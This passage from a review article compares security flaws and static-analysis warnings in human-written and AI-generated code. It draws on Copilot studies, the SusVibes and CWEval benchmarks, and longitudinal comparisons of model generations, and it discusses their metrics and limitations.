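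### Warnings in half a million functions

Automatic checks can compare people and models directly on the same tasks, though with a much looser definition of a defect. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared each of 507,044 Python and Java functions from GitHub with versions that three models wrote from its description. It used static analysis tools, which search code for suspicious patterns without running it.

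| Share of functions with at least one warning | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Human programmers | 55.5% | 34.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 38.7% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 61.0% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 62.5% | 27.2% |

Neither people nor models consistently wrote better code, but they tended to trigger different warnings. The most common warning in the models' Python code was for unused function arguments, and Qwen triggered it 213,264 times. In Java, the models often left in commands that print messages to the screen. Java functions written by people had more warnings about complicated logic and overly broad error handling.

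Many of these warnings do not indicate bugs. Almost half of those for human Python code were about accessing parts of an object that are private by convention, which experienced programmers often do on purpose. Human Python code had about 118 warnings per 1,000 lines, and GPT-3.5's had 94. Excluding the private-access warnings reverses the order, with about 63 for human code and 91 for GPT-3.5's.

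The security warnings also differed in type. GPT-3.5's Python code triggered 13,419 warnings for command injection, where an attacker can insert operating system commands, compared with 2,243 in the human code. But the human code had 13,157 warnings for failing to check for unusual conditions, compared with 1,539 in GPT-3.5's. Part of the difference may arise because a function in a real project can leave dangerous operations to shared code elsewhere, while a model writing a single function has to include them. The human functions also came from popular projects, where other people may have reviewed and corrected them, while the models had one attempt.

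*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) added 280,518 C functions. In C, the pattern for serious security warnings reversed, and human code had more of them, particularly for unsafe use of memory. The models may have avoided some of these risks by writing less. Their C functions averaged 11 lines, compared with 26 for the human ones. Based on the code's length and structure, Improta and colleagues think the models left out error handling and special cases. That would fit the missed cases that Tambon and colleagues found.

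The models' code was also more uniform than human code. Improta and colleagues replaced all names and values with placeholders and measured how predictable the remaining structure was. Human Python code had an entropy of about 0.95 bits per token, compared with 0.75 to 0.82 for the three models. Each model's code was also more similar to the other models' code than to human code. One would expect this if models average over many programmers.

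### How the mix changes with newer models

Codex was the strongest of the three models in Tambon and colleagues' sample. It had the smallest share of syntax errors, and missed special cases made up the largest share of its errors. Gao and colleagues describe a similar shift in OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to GPT-4o, in which low-level errors decreased and mistakes in logic and meaning became more prominent. They warn that some versions were studied much more than others, which affects how many types of bug researchers found.

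The shift makes the remaining errors look more human, but newer models do not necessarily make more human-like errors. Suppose a weak model fails 500 of 1,000 tasks and misses a special case in 10% of the failures, while a stronger one fails 150 and misses a special case in 30%. The stronger model's share is three times as high, but it misses fewer special cases (45 instead of 50). Tambon and colleagues' percentages describe only programs that failed, so they cannot show whether Codex missed special cases more often than the other models.

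The errors that people rarely make have not disappeared. Invented objects, wrong attributes and silly mistakes together made up 27% of the labels for both CodeGen and Codex. The few studies of GPT-4o that Gao and colleagues reviewed reported mainly hallucinations and reasoning errors.

There is little evidence on the types of error that current models make. Improta and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks and found defect warnings in about two thirds of them and security warnings in about a third. They chose the tasks from those that caused the most warnings in the main study, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary work. The tools that produced the warnings also do not test whether a program does what the user wanted, and stronger models' errors seem to be mostly failures to do so.

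## Tasks where a person once introduced a vulnerability, from Copilot to coding agents

A program can do everything its user asked for and still contain a security flaw, so security tests can show whether models correct human mistakes that functional tests miss. The first such tests, in 2021 and 2022, evaluated GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. In newer tests, coding agents must write whole features at places where a programmer once introduced a known vulnerability.

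### Early tests of Copilot

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues wrote 89 unfinished programs that were easy to complete insecurely, based on a public list of the 25 most dangerous types of software weakness. Copilot, which then ran on Codex, produced 1,689 completed programs, and about 40% of them were vulnerable.

That figure describes a 2021 product. It does not measure how often Copilot wrote insecure code in ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks that invite flaws. They looked only for the flaw each task was designed to invite, and did not test whether the programs worked. Later researchers disagree about the prompts. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, a summary of a field study, says that they often contained partly vulnerable code, which probably inflated the rate. But *From Model to Breach* (Vallez, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025), which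 reused some of the prompts, says that the tested flaw was absent until a model completed the program. Pearce and colleagues did not give the tasks to programmers, so there is no human rate to compare with the 40%.

Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022), in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, tested Copilot on 153 vulnerabilities that programmers had introduced in open-source C and C++ projects. The vulnerabilities were published between 2017 and 2019 and later fixed. For each one, they deleted the flawed lines and everything after them, then accepted Copilot's top suggestion for what came next. When a suggestion exactly matched neither the flawed nor the fixed code, three graduate students compared it with both, without knowing which was which.

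| | Original flaw | Fix | Neither | Bug-to-fix ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches only | 35 (22.9%) | 31 (20.3%) | 87 (56.8%) | 1.13 |
| After the students' review | 51 (33.3%) | 39 (25.5%) | 63 (41.2%) | 1.31 |

In one success, the original programmer had checked that a message contained a device number but not that it contained a target number. Given the code up to the word `if`, Copilot wrote both checks. It did worst on flaws where the programmer had failed to validate input (CWE-20), repeating the flaw every time its suggestion resembled either the original or the fixed code. The fix for such a flaw often adds a line, and nothing in the code before it may show that the line is missing.

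Copilot wrote the fix more often for recent vulnerabilities, in 15.7% of the cases from 2017 and 40.6% of those from 2019. It repeated the flaw in about a third of cases in every year. The yearly groups were small, with only 32 cases from 2019. Copilot may also have seen some of the fixes in training. Asare and colleagues doubted that memorisation explained their results, because GitHub had reported that only about 1% of Copilot's longer suggestions copied its training data. But that figure does not measure how often Copilot copies when the prompt comes from a file it may have seen.

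### A sample made only of human failures

Asare and colleagues tested Copilot at 153 places that they chose because a person had introduced a vulnerability there. The experiment therefore doesn't support their conclusion that Copilot is not as bad as human developers at introducing vulnerabilities. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) cites the same work as evidence that models and people perform about equally well, but the experiment doesn't support that claim either, for the same reason.

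Suppose two equally careful programmers each introduce a flaw at 20 of 100 places, and their mistakes are unrelated. The second will fail at about 4 of the 20 places where the first failed. A test on those 20 places makes the second programmer look five times as good, and a test on the places where the second failed would favor the first by the same amount.

If $H$ means that the human wrote a flaw at a given place and $M$ means that the model did, the experiment estimates $P(M\mid H)$, the model's failure rate where the human failed. The model's overall rate also depends on the places where the human succeeded:

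$$P(M)=P(M\mid H)\,P(H)+P(M\mid \text{not }H)\,\bigl(1-P(H)\bigr)$$

If people introduce a flaw at 1% of places and the model repeats a third of those flaws, the model would be as bad as people overall by introducing flaws at just 0.7% of the places they got right. The experiment did not test any places that people got right. The researchers also did not check the 63 suggestions that matched neither version for other vulnerabilities, so it is unknown whether those were safe.

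A fairer comparison gives people the same tasks with and without an AI tool. Two early user studies did this and reached different results. In a study by Perry and colleagues, summarised in *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, 47 people did five short security-related tasks, and those with an AI assistant often wrote less secure code. Sandoval and colleagues found no significant difference, though their tasks involved only low-level C code, as Morkonda and colleagues point out. Both studies measured what people did with a model's help, including which suggestions they accepted.

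Tasks where a person once introduced a vulnerability are still useful for comparing models with each other, because every model gets the same tasks. The main complication is that one model may have memorized more of the fixes than another.

### The 2021 scenarios on newer models

In *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code*, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023) repeated the Python tasks from the first Copilot study with a later version of Copilot. Vallez and colleagues gave 17 of the first study's tasks to 15 versions of open models, after correcting coding errors in four of the tasks. They drew 25 completions per task at a temperature of 0.2 and checked them with CodeQL, a static analysis tool. The table gives the share of syntactically valid completions that had the flaw being tested for. The instruction-tuned versions were further trained to follow requests.

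| Model | Parameters | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 34B | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| CodeLlama | 70B | 27.5% | 37.4% |
| StarCoder2 | 15B | 32.2% | 12.0% |
| CodeGemma | 7B | 32.8% | 10.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 33B | 20.9% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 32B | 28.2% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 30.5B | not tested | 18.2% |

Vallez and colleagues conclude that the security of open code models has hardly changed in three years. That fits the base versions, but three of the instruction-tuned versions wrote vulnerable code less than half as often as their base versions. Larger or newer models were not reliably more secure. The smallest model had the lowest rate of vulnerable code and the largest had the highest, and Qwen3-Coder did worse than Qwen2.5-Coder. The test did not check whether the programs worked, so a model could score well with secure code that failed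 to do its task.

A simple percentage counts a minor flaw the same as a severe one, and may depend on the exact wording of the prompt. Vallez and colleagues therefore propose a severity score called Prompt Exposure. For a prompt $x$, they collect a set $\Phi_x$ containing the prompt and $N$ rewordings of it, and calculate

$$\text{PE}_x=\max\left(0,\ \log_2\left[\frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{y\in\Phi_x}2^{S_y}\,P_y\,R_y\right]\right)$$

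where $S_y$ is the typical severity of the flaw on a standard scale from 0 to 10, $P_y$ is the share of valid completions that have it, and $R_y$ is an estimate of how likely people are to use that wording. If a flaw has severity 8, appears in a quarter of completions and $R_y$ is 1 for every wording, the score is $\log_2(256\times 0.25)=6$. Halving the share lowers the score by only one point, so a severe flaw keeps a high score even if it is fairly rare. A model's overall score, Model Exposure, averages $2^{\text{PE}}$ over all the prompts and takes the logarithm again.

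The researchers calculated these scores for seven instruction-tuned models, using ten rewordings of each task. One path traversal task scored 6.9 or 7.0 for every model. In path traversal, a program opens whatever file the user names, including private files elsewhere on the computer. The three SQL injection tasks scored close to zero for nearly every model. The models seem to have learned to write database queries safely, but they still consistently make the path traversal error. One would expect this pattern if low-temperature sampling removes rare errors and makes common ones nearly certain.

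The overall scores are less informative. They ranged only from 3.9 to 4.9, and the 70-billion-parameter CodeLlama scored best despite writing vulnerable code most often, partly because many of its flaws were of a less severe type. Single tasks also had a large effect on the scores. Qwen3-Coder scored 4.7 but would have scored about 4.0 without its flaw in one command injection task.

More capable models still trigger many security warnings on tasks based on the 2021 ones. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, gave four Claude models 26 plain-English requests that other researchers had adapted from the original programs. The share of first drafts that drew no warning from either of two scanners was 54.4% for Opus 4.8, 46.9% for Sonnet 4.6, 34.8% for Sonnet 5 and 30.6% for Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 5 did worse than the older Sonnet 4.6. These rates are not comparable with the 40% for Copilot,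 because Surikov counted every type of warning, not just the flaw each task was designed to invite.

### SusVibes: features that people first wrote insecurely

Short completions poorly represent how people now use coding agents. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a test built from 200 features in 108 open-source Python projects. "Vibe coding" means asking an agent for software and accepting the result with little supervision.

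For each task, the researchers found a commit that fixed a vulnerability, went back to the version before that commit, and removed the flawed feature. An AI agent then wrote a request for that feature without mentioning security. The functional tests came from the version before the fix, and the security tests from the fix itself. They kept a task only if the flawed human version passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the repaired version passed both.

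One task, from the web framework Django, asks the agent to write `verify_password()`, which compares the password a visitor enters with the scrambled version in the database. The secure version takes almost the same time in every case. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a function that gave the right answers but returned immediately if the account had no usable password. An attacker could detect the faster response, work out which usernames exist, and target those accounts with phishing or stolen passwords. The function passed the functional tests because they didn't check how long it took.

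Two measures help in comparing the results. If $f$ is the share of tasks where the code passes the functional tests and $s$ is the share where it passes both the functional and the security tests, then

$$\text{functionality-security gap}=f-s \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{conditional vulnerability rate}=\frac{f-s}{f}$$

The gap is the share of all tasks where the agent delivers working but vulnerable code. The conditional vulnerability rate is the share of working programs that are vulnerable, so it does not rise just because an agent completes more tasks. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the reported scores for three models in three agent frameworks, the programs that let a model read files and run commands.

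| Framework | Model | Functional | Functional and secure | Gap in points | Conditional vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | 61.0% | 10.5% | 50.5 | 83% |
| SWE-agent | Kimi K2 | 22.5% | 6.0% | 16.5 | 73% |
| SWE-agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.5% | 7.0% | 12.5 | 64% |
| OpenHands | Claude 4 Sonnet | 49.5% | 12.5% | 37.0 | 75% |
| OpenHands | Kimi K2 | 37.0% | 9.0% | 28.0 | 76% |
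| OpenHands | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.5% | 8.5% | 13.0 | 60% |
| Claude Code | Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.0% | 6.0% | 38.0 | 86% |
| Claude Code | Kimi K2 | 43.5% | 8.0% | 35.5 | 82% |
| Claude Code | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.0% | 4.5% | 10.5 | 70% |

Claude 4 Sonnet completed the most tasks in every framework and Gemini 2.5 Pro the fewest, but Gemini's working code was the least likely to be vulnerable. This could be because Gemini solved easier tasks. When Zhao and colleagues compared only the 29 tasks that all three models had solved in OpenHands, Gemini's code was secure in 8 (27.6%), Kimi's in 6 (20.7%) and Claude's in 5 (17.2%). These differences are too small to show that the more capable model writes less secure code.

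A later version of the study allows a comparison within the Gemini family. Five software engineers had found that some security tests were too closely tied to the original fix and could reject other safe solutions, so the researchers revised the tests and kept 186 tasks. Adding up the results, which are broken down by number of files edited, gives functional scores in SWE-agent of 18.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 37.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The share of tasks solved both correctly and securely rose from 6.5% to 12.9%. The share with working but vulnerable solutions also doubled, from 11.8% to 24.2%. The conditional vulnerability rate stayed at 65%, so the newer model's working code was no safer on average.

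SusVibes, like the Copilot experiment with C and C++ code, includes only tasks where a person introduced a vulnerability, so it cannot show whether agents are more careful than people.

All of these runs already included a general reminder to follow security best practices. Zhao and colleagues tried two more specific instructions with Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent. Telling the agent which type of weakness to avoid left the secure score at 10.5% and lowered the functional score from 61.0% to 56.0%. Asking it to first pick the likely weaknesses from a list lowered the secure score to 9.5% and the functional score to 52.5%. Naming the weakness made vulnerable programs secure in 4.0% of tasks, but previously secure programs stopped working in 3.4%.

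### Newer agents on the same tasks

Agents have improved considerably on SusVibes since then. Endor Labs runs an adapted version and publishes the results in its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* and in posts by its researcher Luca Compagna. The company sells security tools for coding agents, so it has an interest in showing that agents need them. In its version, it also asks agents to follow security best practices, and it leaves tasks with overly strict tests out of the scores. The latest scores come from two of the posts, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026). The table compares models within each of two agent frameworks, roughly from oldest to newest. The last two columns are again calculated from the scores.

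| Framework | Model | Functional | Functional and secure | Gap in points | Conditional vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 39.2 | 87% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 60.3 | 88% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 67.6 | 86% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 59.7 | 78% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 59.2 | 80% |
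| Claude Code | Claude Fable 5 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 40.7 | 67% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 41.3 | 56% |
| Claude Code | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 49.8 | 57% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 21.8% | 41.3 | 65% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% | 40.2 | 64% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 47.5 | 70% |
| Codex | GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 48.0 | 58% |

From Claude Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.6, the functional score rose by 33 points, but the secure score rose by less than 5. Later Claude models improved mainly on security. Fable 5.1's working code is much less likely to be vulnerable than Sonnet 4's (57% against 87%), but it completes almost twice as many tasks, so the gap between its functional and secure scores is wider. Someone who accepts all working code would therefore get vulnerable code on more of these tasks from Fable 5.1 than from Sonnet 4.

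Models with similar functional scores can also differ in security. In the agent framework Cursor, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 84.9% for function, but GPT-5.5 was secure on 24.0% of tasks and Opus 4.6 on only 11.2%. Scores depend on the framework too. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Fable 5 scored 72.6% for function and 29% for security in Cursor, well above its scores in Claude Code.

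Since SusVibes uses old public vulnerabilities, a model may remember the fix. Endor Labs checks solutions for signs of this and of other shortcuts, such as finding the fix online, and counts the ones it catches as failures. This lowered the secure score from 46.4% to 32.4% for Opus 5, from 31.8% to 19.6% for Fable 5, and from 41.3% to 37.4% for Fable 5.1. So remembering human code sometimes makes a model's output safer, because the model can remember the correction as well as the bug.

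Counting remembered fixes as failures also penalises a model, since it might have solved some of those tasks without remembering the fix. Excluding these tasks would be fairer. If each functional solution that Endor Labs removed counts as one such task, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 were each secure on about 40% of the remaining tasks, which eliminates the 5-point lead in the table.

At least some of the secure solutions look like real corrections. Home Assistant, a program for controlling home devices, once let anyone on the network read its error log, which could contain sensitive data. The original programmers had served the log as a static file, and static files bypassed the login check. Fable 5.1 read the code that handles static files, found the bypass and required a login to read the log. Compagna found no sign that the model had looked up or recalled the fix, and no other agent on the leaderboard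 had solved the task.

### More languages and no security reminder

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six frontier agents on code in seven languages, without asking them to write secure code. Of the 150 vulnerabilities it used, 115 were public, and security experts had adapted the other 35 from their companies' Java code. Each vulnerability was used for three tasks: fill in the missing functions, write the missing files, or rebuild a larger part of the project. The security tests attack the running program, so an agent cannot pass by writing code that only looks safe.

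The agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, but passed both the functional and security tests on only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 passed both most often. These figures mean that at least 65% of each agent's working programs were vulnerable. The rate in everyday work is probably lower, because Wu and colleagues favoured public vulnerabilities with large fixes in large projects.

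The best agent wrote secure, working code in all three tasks for only 12% of the vulnerabilities. An agent with a 25% success rate would score 25% on this measure if it always succeeded on the same vulnerabilities, and about 1.6% if its successes were random. An agent can therefore avoid a flaw in one task and write it in another task based on the same vulnerability. Asking for more code lowered the functional scores but not the secure ones.

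Agents almost never avoided flaws that depended on a policy the request didn't state. Similarly, the models in the exposure study often failed to correct project-specific numbers in Java code.

### AI-written code in real projects

Field studies look at code that developers got from AI in their own work, where most tasks do not invite a particular flaw. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (Fu et al., 2023) examined code that Copilot had written and developers had used in public projects. About 36% of it contained at least one known type of weakness, according to Majdinasab and colleagues. A larger analysis by Schreiber and Tippe, cited by Surikov, found detectable weaknesses in 12.1% of 7,703 GitHub files whose developers credited an AI tool, with the highest rates in Python.

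The two studies used different samples, so the difference between 36% and 12% does not show that AI-written code became safer. Developers also choose which suggestions to keep and may edit them, which means neither figure measures the models alone. Both samples miss AI-written code that nobody labelled. A comparison with people would need human-written code for similar tasks, checked with the same tools.

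*Can AI find and repair insecure code?* reports a much lower rate of vulnerabilities than the other studies. The researchers scanned 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code from DevGPT, a collection of developers' conversations with ChatGPT, and checked the warnings by hand. They confirmed 56 vulnerabilities in 48 of them, or about 2%. Part of the difference probably comes from the manual check, which removed false alarms. The scanners may also have missed flaws, especially because many of the pieces were fragments without the surrounding code.

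These researchers conclude that AI-written code is about as likely to be vulnerable as code written by developers. Their estimate is rough because, with 48 vulnerable files, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1.5% to 2.7%. The result also reflects the tasks that developers brought to ChatGPT, which may differ from the work they did themselves.

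## Successive model generations on the same security tests

A coding agent's score depends on both the model and the framework around it, which makes it hard to tell how much the models themselves improve between releases. Two studies from 2026 avoid this problem by giving successive versions of the same models a fixed set of single-function tasks. In most model families, the newest version wrote secure code more often than the oldest. But nearly every model still made certain mistakes almost every time, and some newer models made mistakes that their predecessors had avoided.

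### How CWEval tests a program

Both studies use the 119 tasks that Peng, Cui and colleagues published in *CWEval* (2025). The set has 25 tasks in Python, 23 in JavaScript, 21 in C++, 20 in C and 19 in Go, plus 11 C tasks about memory errors. Together they cover 31 types of weakness.

For each task, the model receives a partial file with the function's name and inputs, a comment describing what the function should do, and the libraries it may use. It then writes the body of the function. The prompts used in both studies don't mention security. One set of tests checks whether the function works, and another runs it on an input designed to trigger a particular weakness. For a function that writes to a log, this input is a message containing a line break. Each task comes with an insecure solution that passes only the functional tests and a secure one that passes both sets.

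A program fails the security test only if the attack works, so code that merely resembles a known flaw does not count against the model. The tests can miss flaws that only a different attack would exploit, so the true rate of insecure code may be higher than the measured rate.

The scores extend pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Func@k counts an attempt as a success if it passes the functional tests, and func-sec@k also requires it to pass the security tests. The functionality-security gap is func@k minus func-sec@k, so it depends on $k$. The conditional vulnerability rate is again the share of working programs that are insecure, here calculated across all the programs for a group of tasks, such as the tasks for one type of weakness.

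With one attempt per task, the gap is the share of all programs that work but are insecure. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passes the functional tests 94% of the time and has a gap of 0.28 (28 percentage points). About 66% of its programs therefore pass both the functional and security tests, and about 30% of its working programs are insecure (0.28 / 0.94).

The gap at $k=1$ matters to someone who accepts the first program, while the gap at $k=50$ shows how often the model can solve a task but rarely or never finds a secure solution. If all 100 programs for a task work but only 2 are secure, the task contributes 0.98 to the gap at $k=1$ but only 0.25 at $k=50$, because a selection of 50 programs will usually include a secure one.

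### Twelve GPT, Claude and Llama models

*Smarter, but Not Safer* (Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, 2026) tests four versions each of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Meta's Llama. It samples ten programs per task at a temperature of 0.8, for 14,280 in total, and reports the scores at $k=10$.

| Family | First and last version | Final func-sec@10 | Final gap in points | Change in gap since the first version |
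|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-4 Turbo → GPT-5.2 | 81.5% | 10.0 | −21.6 |
| Claude Sonnet | 3.5 → 4.5 | 75% | 17.7 | −12.9 |
| Llama | 3 → 4 Scout | about 64% | 25.2 | −1.9 (not significant) |

The study's title and summary are more pessimistic than these results. Cannavale and colleagues call the improvement in GPT and Claude marginal, citing a change of about 5 points, which is roughly the change in the first step of the series, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o. Over all four versions, GPT's gap fell by about two thirds and Claude's by about 40%. Functional scores on these tasks were high from the start and levelled off between 90% and 95%, so most of the change came from improved security. Only Llama showed no clear progress.

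### Thirty-two models from seven families

In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with more model families and more samples. They chose three successive versions from each of seven developers: Google and OpenAI, which keep their model weights private, and Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax, which publish theirs. The study covers 380,800 programs, with 100 per task from each of 32 models.

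The table shows how the gap changed from each family's first flagship (its main large model) to its newest. The months are calculated from the release dates.

| Family | First and newest flagship | Months apart | Change in gap at k = 1 | Change in gap at k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o → GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 | −17.5 | −14.8 |
| DeepSeek | V3 → V4 Pro | 16 | −9.4 | −16.0 |
| MiniMax | M2.1 → M3 | 5 | −5.6 | −8.5 |
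| Qwen | Qwen 3 → Qwen 3.5 | 10 | −5.0 | −3.3 (not significant) |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5 → GLM 5.2 | 11 | −4.6 | −7.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 → Kimi K2.7 Code | 7 | −3.7 | not significant |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro → Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | −2.7 (not significant) | −10.7 |

The gap narrowed significantly in every model family for at least one value of $k$, the number of attempts, but it did not close in any of them. At $k=1$, the newest flagship models' gaps ranged from 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

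Google's results show that security can improve while the gap stays nearly the same. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed the functional tests 69% of the time with a gap of about 31 points, so about 38% of its programs were both working and secure, compared with 66% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The functional score rose almost as much as the share of programs that were both working and secure, so the gap barely changed. The share of working programs that were insecure fell from about 44% to 30%. Someone who accepts every working program would still get nearly as many insecure ones from the newer model on the same tasks, but each working program is more likely to be secure.

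OpenAI made all its progress between GPT-4o and GPT-5. GPT-5's gap was about 10 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's is slightly wider, though the two are not strictly comparable because GPT-5 ran at a temperature of 1 instead of 0.8. The security company Veracode (2025) saw a similar jump on its own 80 tasks, where OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models improved clearly but most other developers' new models did not.

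Reasoning alone does not explain OpenAI's progress. In the study by Cannavale and colleagues, GPT-4.1, which does not write out intermediate steps, had a gap 14.4 points narrower than GPT-4 Turbo's. GPT-5.2, tested with its reasoning switched off, had the narrowest gap of all twelve models.

Progress was not steady in the other families either. At $k=50$, the middle versions of Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot had wider gaps than the first versions, by 7.4, 4.2 and 3.6 points. At $k=1$, their gaps hardly changed. The middle versions seem unable to write secure solutions to some tasks that the first versions could solve securely, though they do about as well on a typical attempt. Qwen's middle model was specialised for code and did not reason, unlike the versions before and after it, but this cannot explain the wider gaps in the other two families, whose models all reasoned.

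### Why the two studies disagree about open models

The studies found similar improvement in OpenAI's GPT family. At $k=1$, the gap fell from 36.0 to 14.4 points in the earlier study and from about 30 to 13 in the later one. Cannavale and colleagues concluded from Llama that open-weight models were not becoming safer, but Santos de Moura and colleagues found progress in all five open-weight families they tested. DeepSeek's gap narrowed about as much as OpenAI's at $k=50$, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a private model, had a gap about as wide as Llama 4 Scout's.

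Santos de Moura and colleagues think the choice of model families explains most of the difference, since one developer cannot represent all open-weight models. Timing probably matters too, because the Llama series ended months before GPT-5.2 came out, while the newest open-weight models in the later study date from 2026. Cannavale and colleagues also used Llama 4 Scout because their hardware could not run the largest model of its generation.

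Both sets of results may overstate the progress. CWEval has been public since January 2025, so newer models may have trained on its tasks. That could raise their scores, but it would not explain why they still fail almost every time on some weaknesses.

### Smaller and larger models of the same generation

A newer flagship is often larger than the one it replaces, so a comparison over time mixes the effects of size and release date. Santos de Moura and colleagues also compared each flagship with a smaller or cheaper model from the same family and stage, where one existed. They compared 11 such pairs at $k=1$ and $k=50$. The two models differed significantly in nine of the 22 comparisons, and the smaller model had the wider gap in eight of those nine.

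The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose gap at $k=1$ was 4.8 points narrower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. But Google released Flash six months after Pro, so this pair does not isolate the effect of size. Models released on the same day give a cleaner comparison. At $k=1$, GPT-5.6 Luna's gap was 6.3 points wider than GPT-5.6 Sol's. DeepSeek V4 Flash (284 billion parameters) solved nearly as many tasks as V4 Pro (1.6 trillion), but its gap was 5.9 points wider.

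The gap can also hide a small model's disadvantage. GLM 4.7 Flash had almost the same gap as the much larger GLM 4.7 because its functional and secure scores were lower by similar amounts. Santos de Moura and colleagues conclude that it is weaker overall but not specifically less secure, yet it is less secure when measured by the conditional vulnerability rate. For example, suppose 80% of one model's programs work and 60% are both working and secure, while the figures for another model are 60% and 40%. Both models have a gap of 20 points, but a quarter of the first model's working programs are insecure, compared with a third of the second's.

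Xu, Wu and colleagues ran CWEval on six smaller open models in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026). They drew ten programs per task and reported the scores at $k=10$. The last two columns are calculated from those scores.

| Model | Release | Functional | Functional and secure | Gap in points | Gap as a share of the functional score |
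|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 79.0% | 43.7% | 35.3 | 45% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2025 | 86.6% | 52.9% | 33.6 | 39% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2026 | 93.3% | 71.4% | 21.9 | 23% |
| Gemma3-4B | 2025 | 62.2% | 30.3% | 31.9 | 51% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2025 | 75.6% | 39.5% | 36.1 | 48% |
| Gemma4-31B | 2026 | 89.9% | 60.5% | 29.4 | 33% |

Among the 2025 models, the larger one in each family had a slightly lower share of solved tasks that had no secure solution. The 2026 models did much better, but they are the largest in the table, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from size.

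The gap also changed between versions of the same size. DeepSeek V3 and V3.2 both have 671 billion parameters, but V3.2's gap at $k=50$ was 11.4 points narrower. The middle versions from Z.ai and Moonshot were the same size as the first versions but had wider gaps. Training choices can therefore improve or worsen security.

Model size had an even less consistent effect in another test by Xu and colleagues, in which some requests specified an unsafe method, such as using the C function `strcpy` to copy a long text into a ten-character space. With no security instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote safe Python code for 33% of the requests and the larger Claude Sonnet 5 for 14%. GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 15% and the larger Sol for 20%. A trained classifier judged whether the code was safe, and the test did not check whether it worked. A model could also score badly by following an unsafe request,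 which is a different failing from choosing an unsafe method unprompted.

### Weaknesses that nearly every model has

Two weaknesses stayed near the maximum rate in almost every model in both longitudinal studies: log injection (CWE-117) and HTTP response splitting (CWE-113). When Santos de Moura and colleagues inspected the Python programs with log injection, they found that the models inserted the message unchanged:

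```python
f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"
```

If `msg` contains a line break followed by text that looks like a log entry, the log will show an event that never happened. Response splitting is the same mistake in a web server's reply. The programs checked the type of each header carefully but did not remove line breaks from its value, so an attacker could add headers or replace the page's content.

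These errors are the most likely to be copied human habits. The insecure line is the obvious one to write, and code containing it can still pass ordinary functional tests. If most of the code in the training data has the same omission, sampling the most likely tokens will not remove it. Models from different developers also make the mistake in the same way, which suggests a common source.

However, neither study counted how often programmers write such lines. The models may also be following the request literally, since a function that should record a message arguably works as described when it records the message exactly. A secure solution needs only one extra step, so difficulty is not the problem. GPT-5 took that step in more than half of its working programs for response splitting, though GPT-5.6 Sol lost part of this gain.

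### Weaknesses that only some families have overcome

Server-side request forgery (CWE-918), in which an attacker makes a server contact an address it should not, became less common in every model family. Progress on other weaknesses varied by developer.

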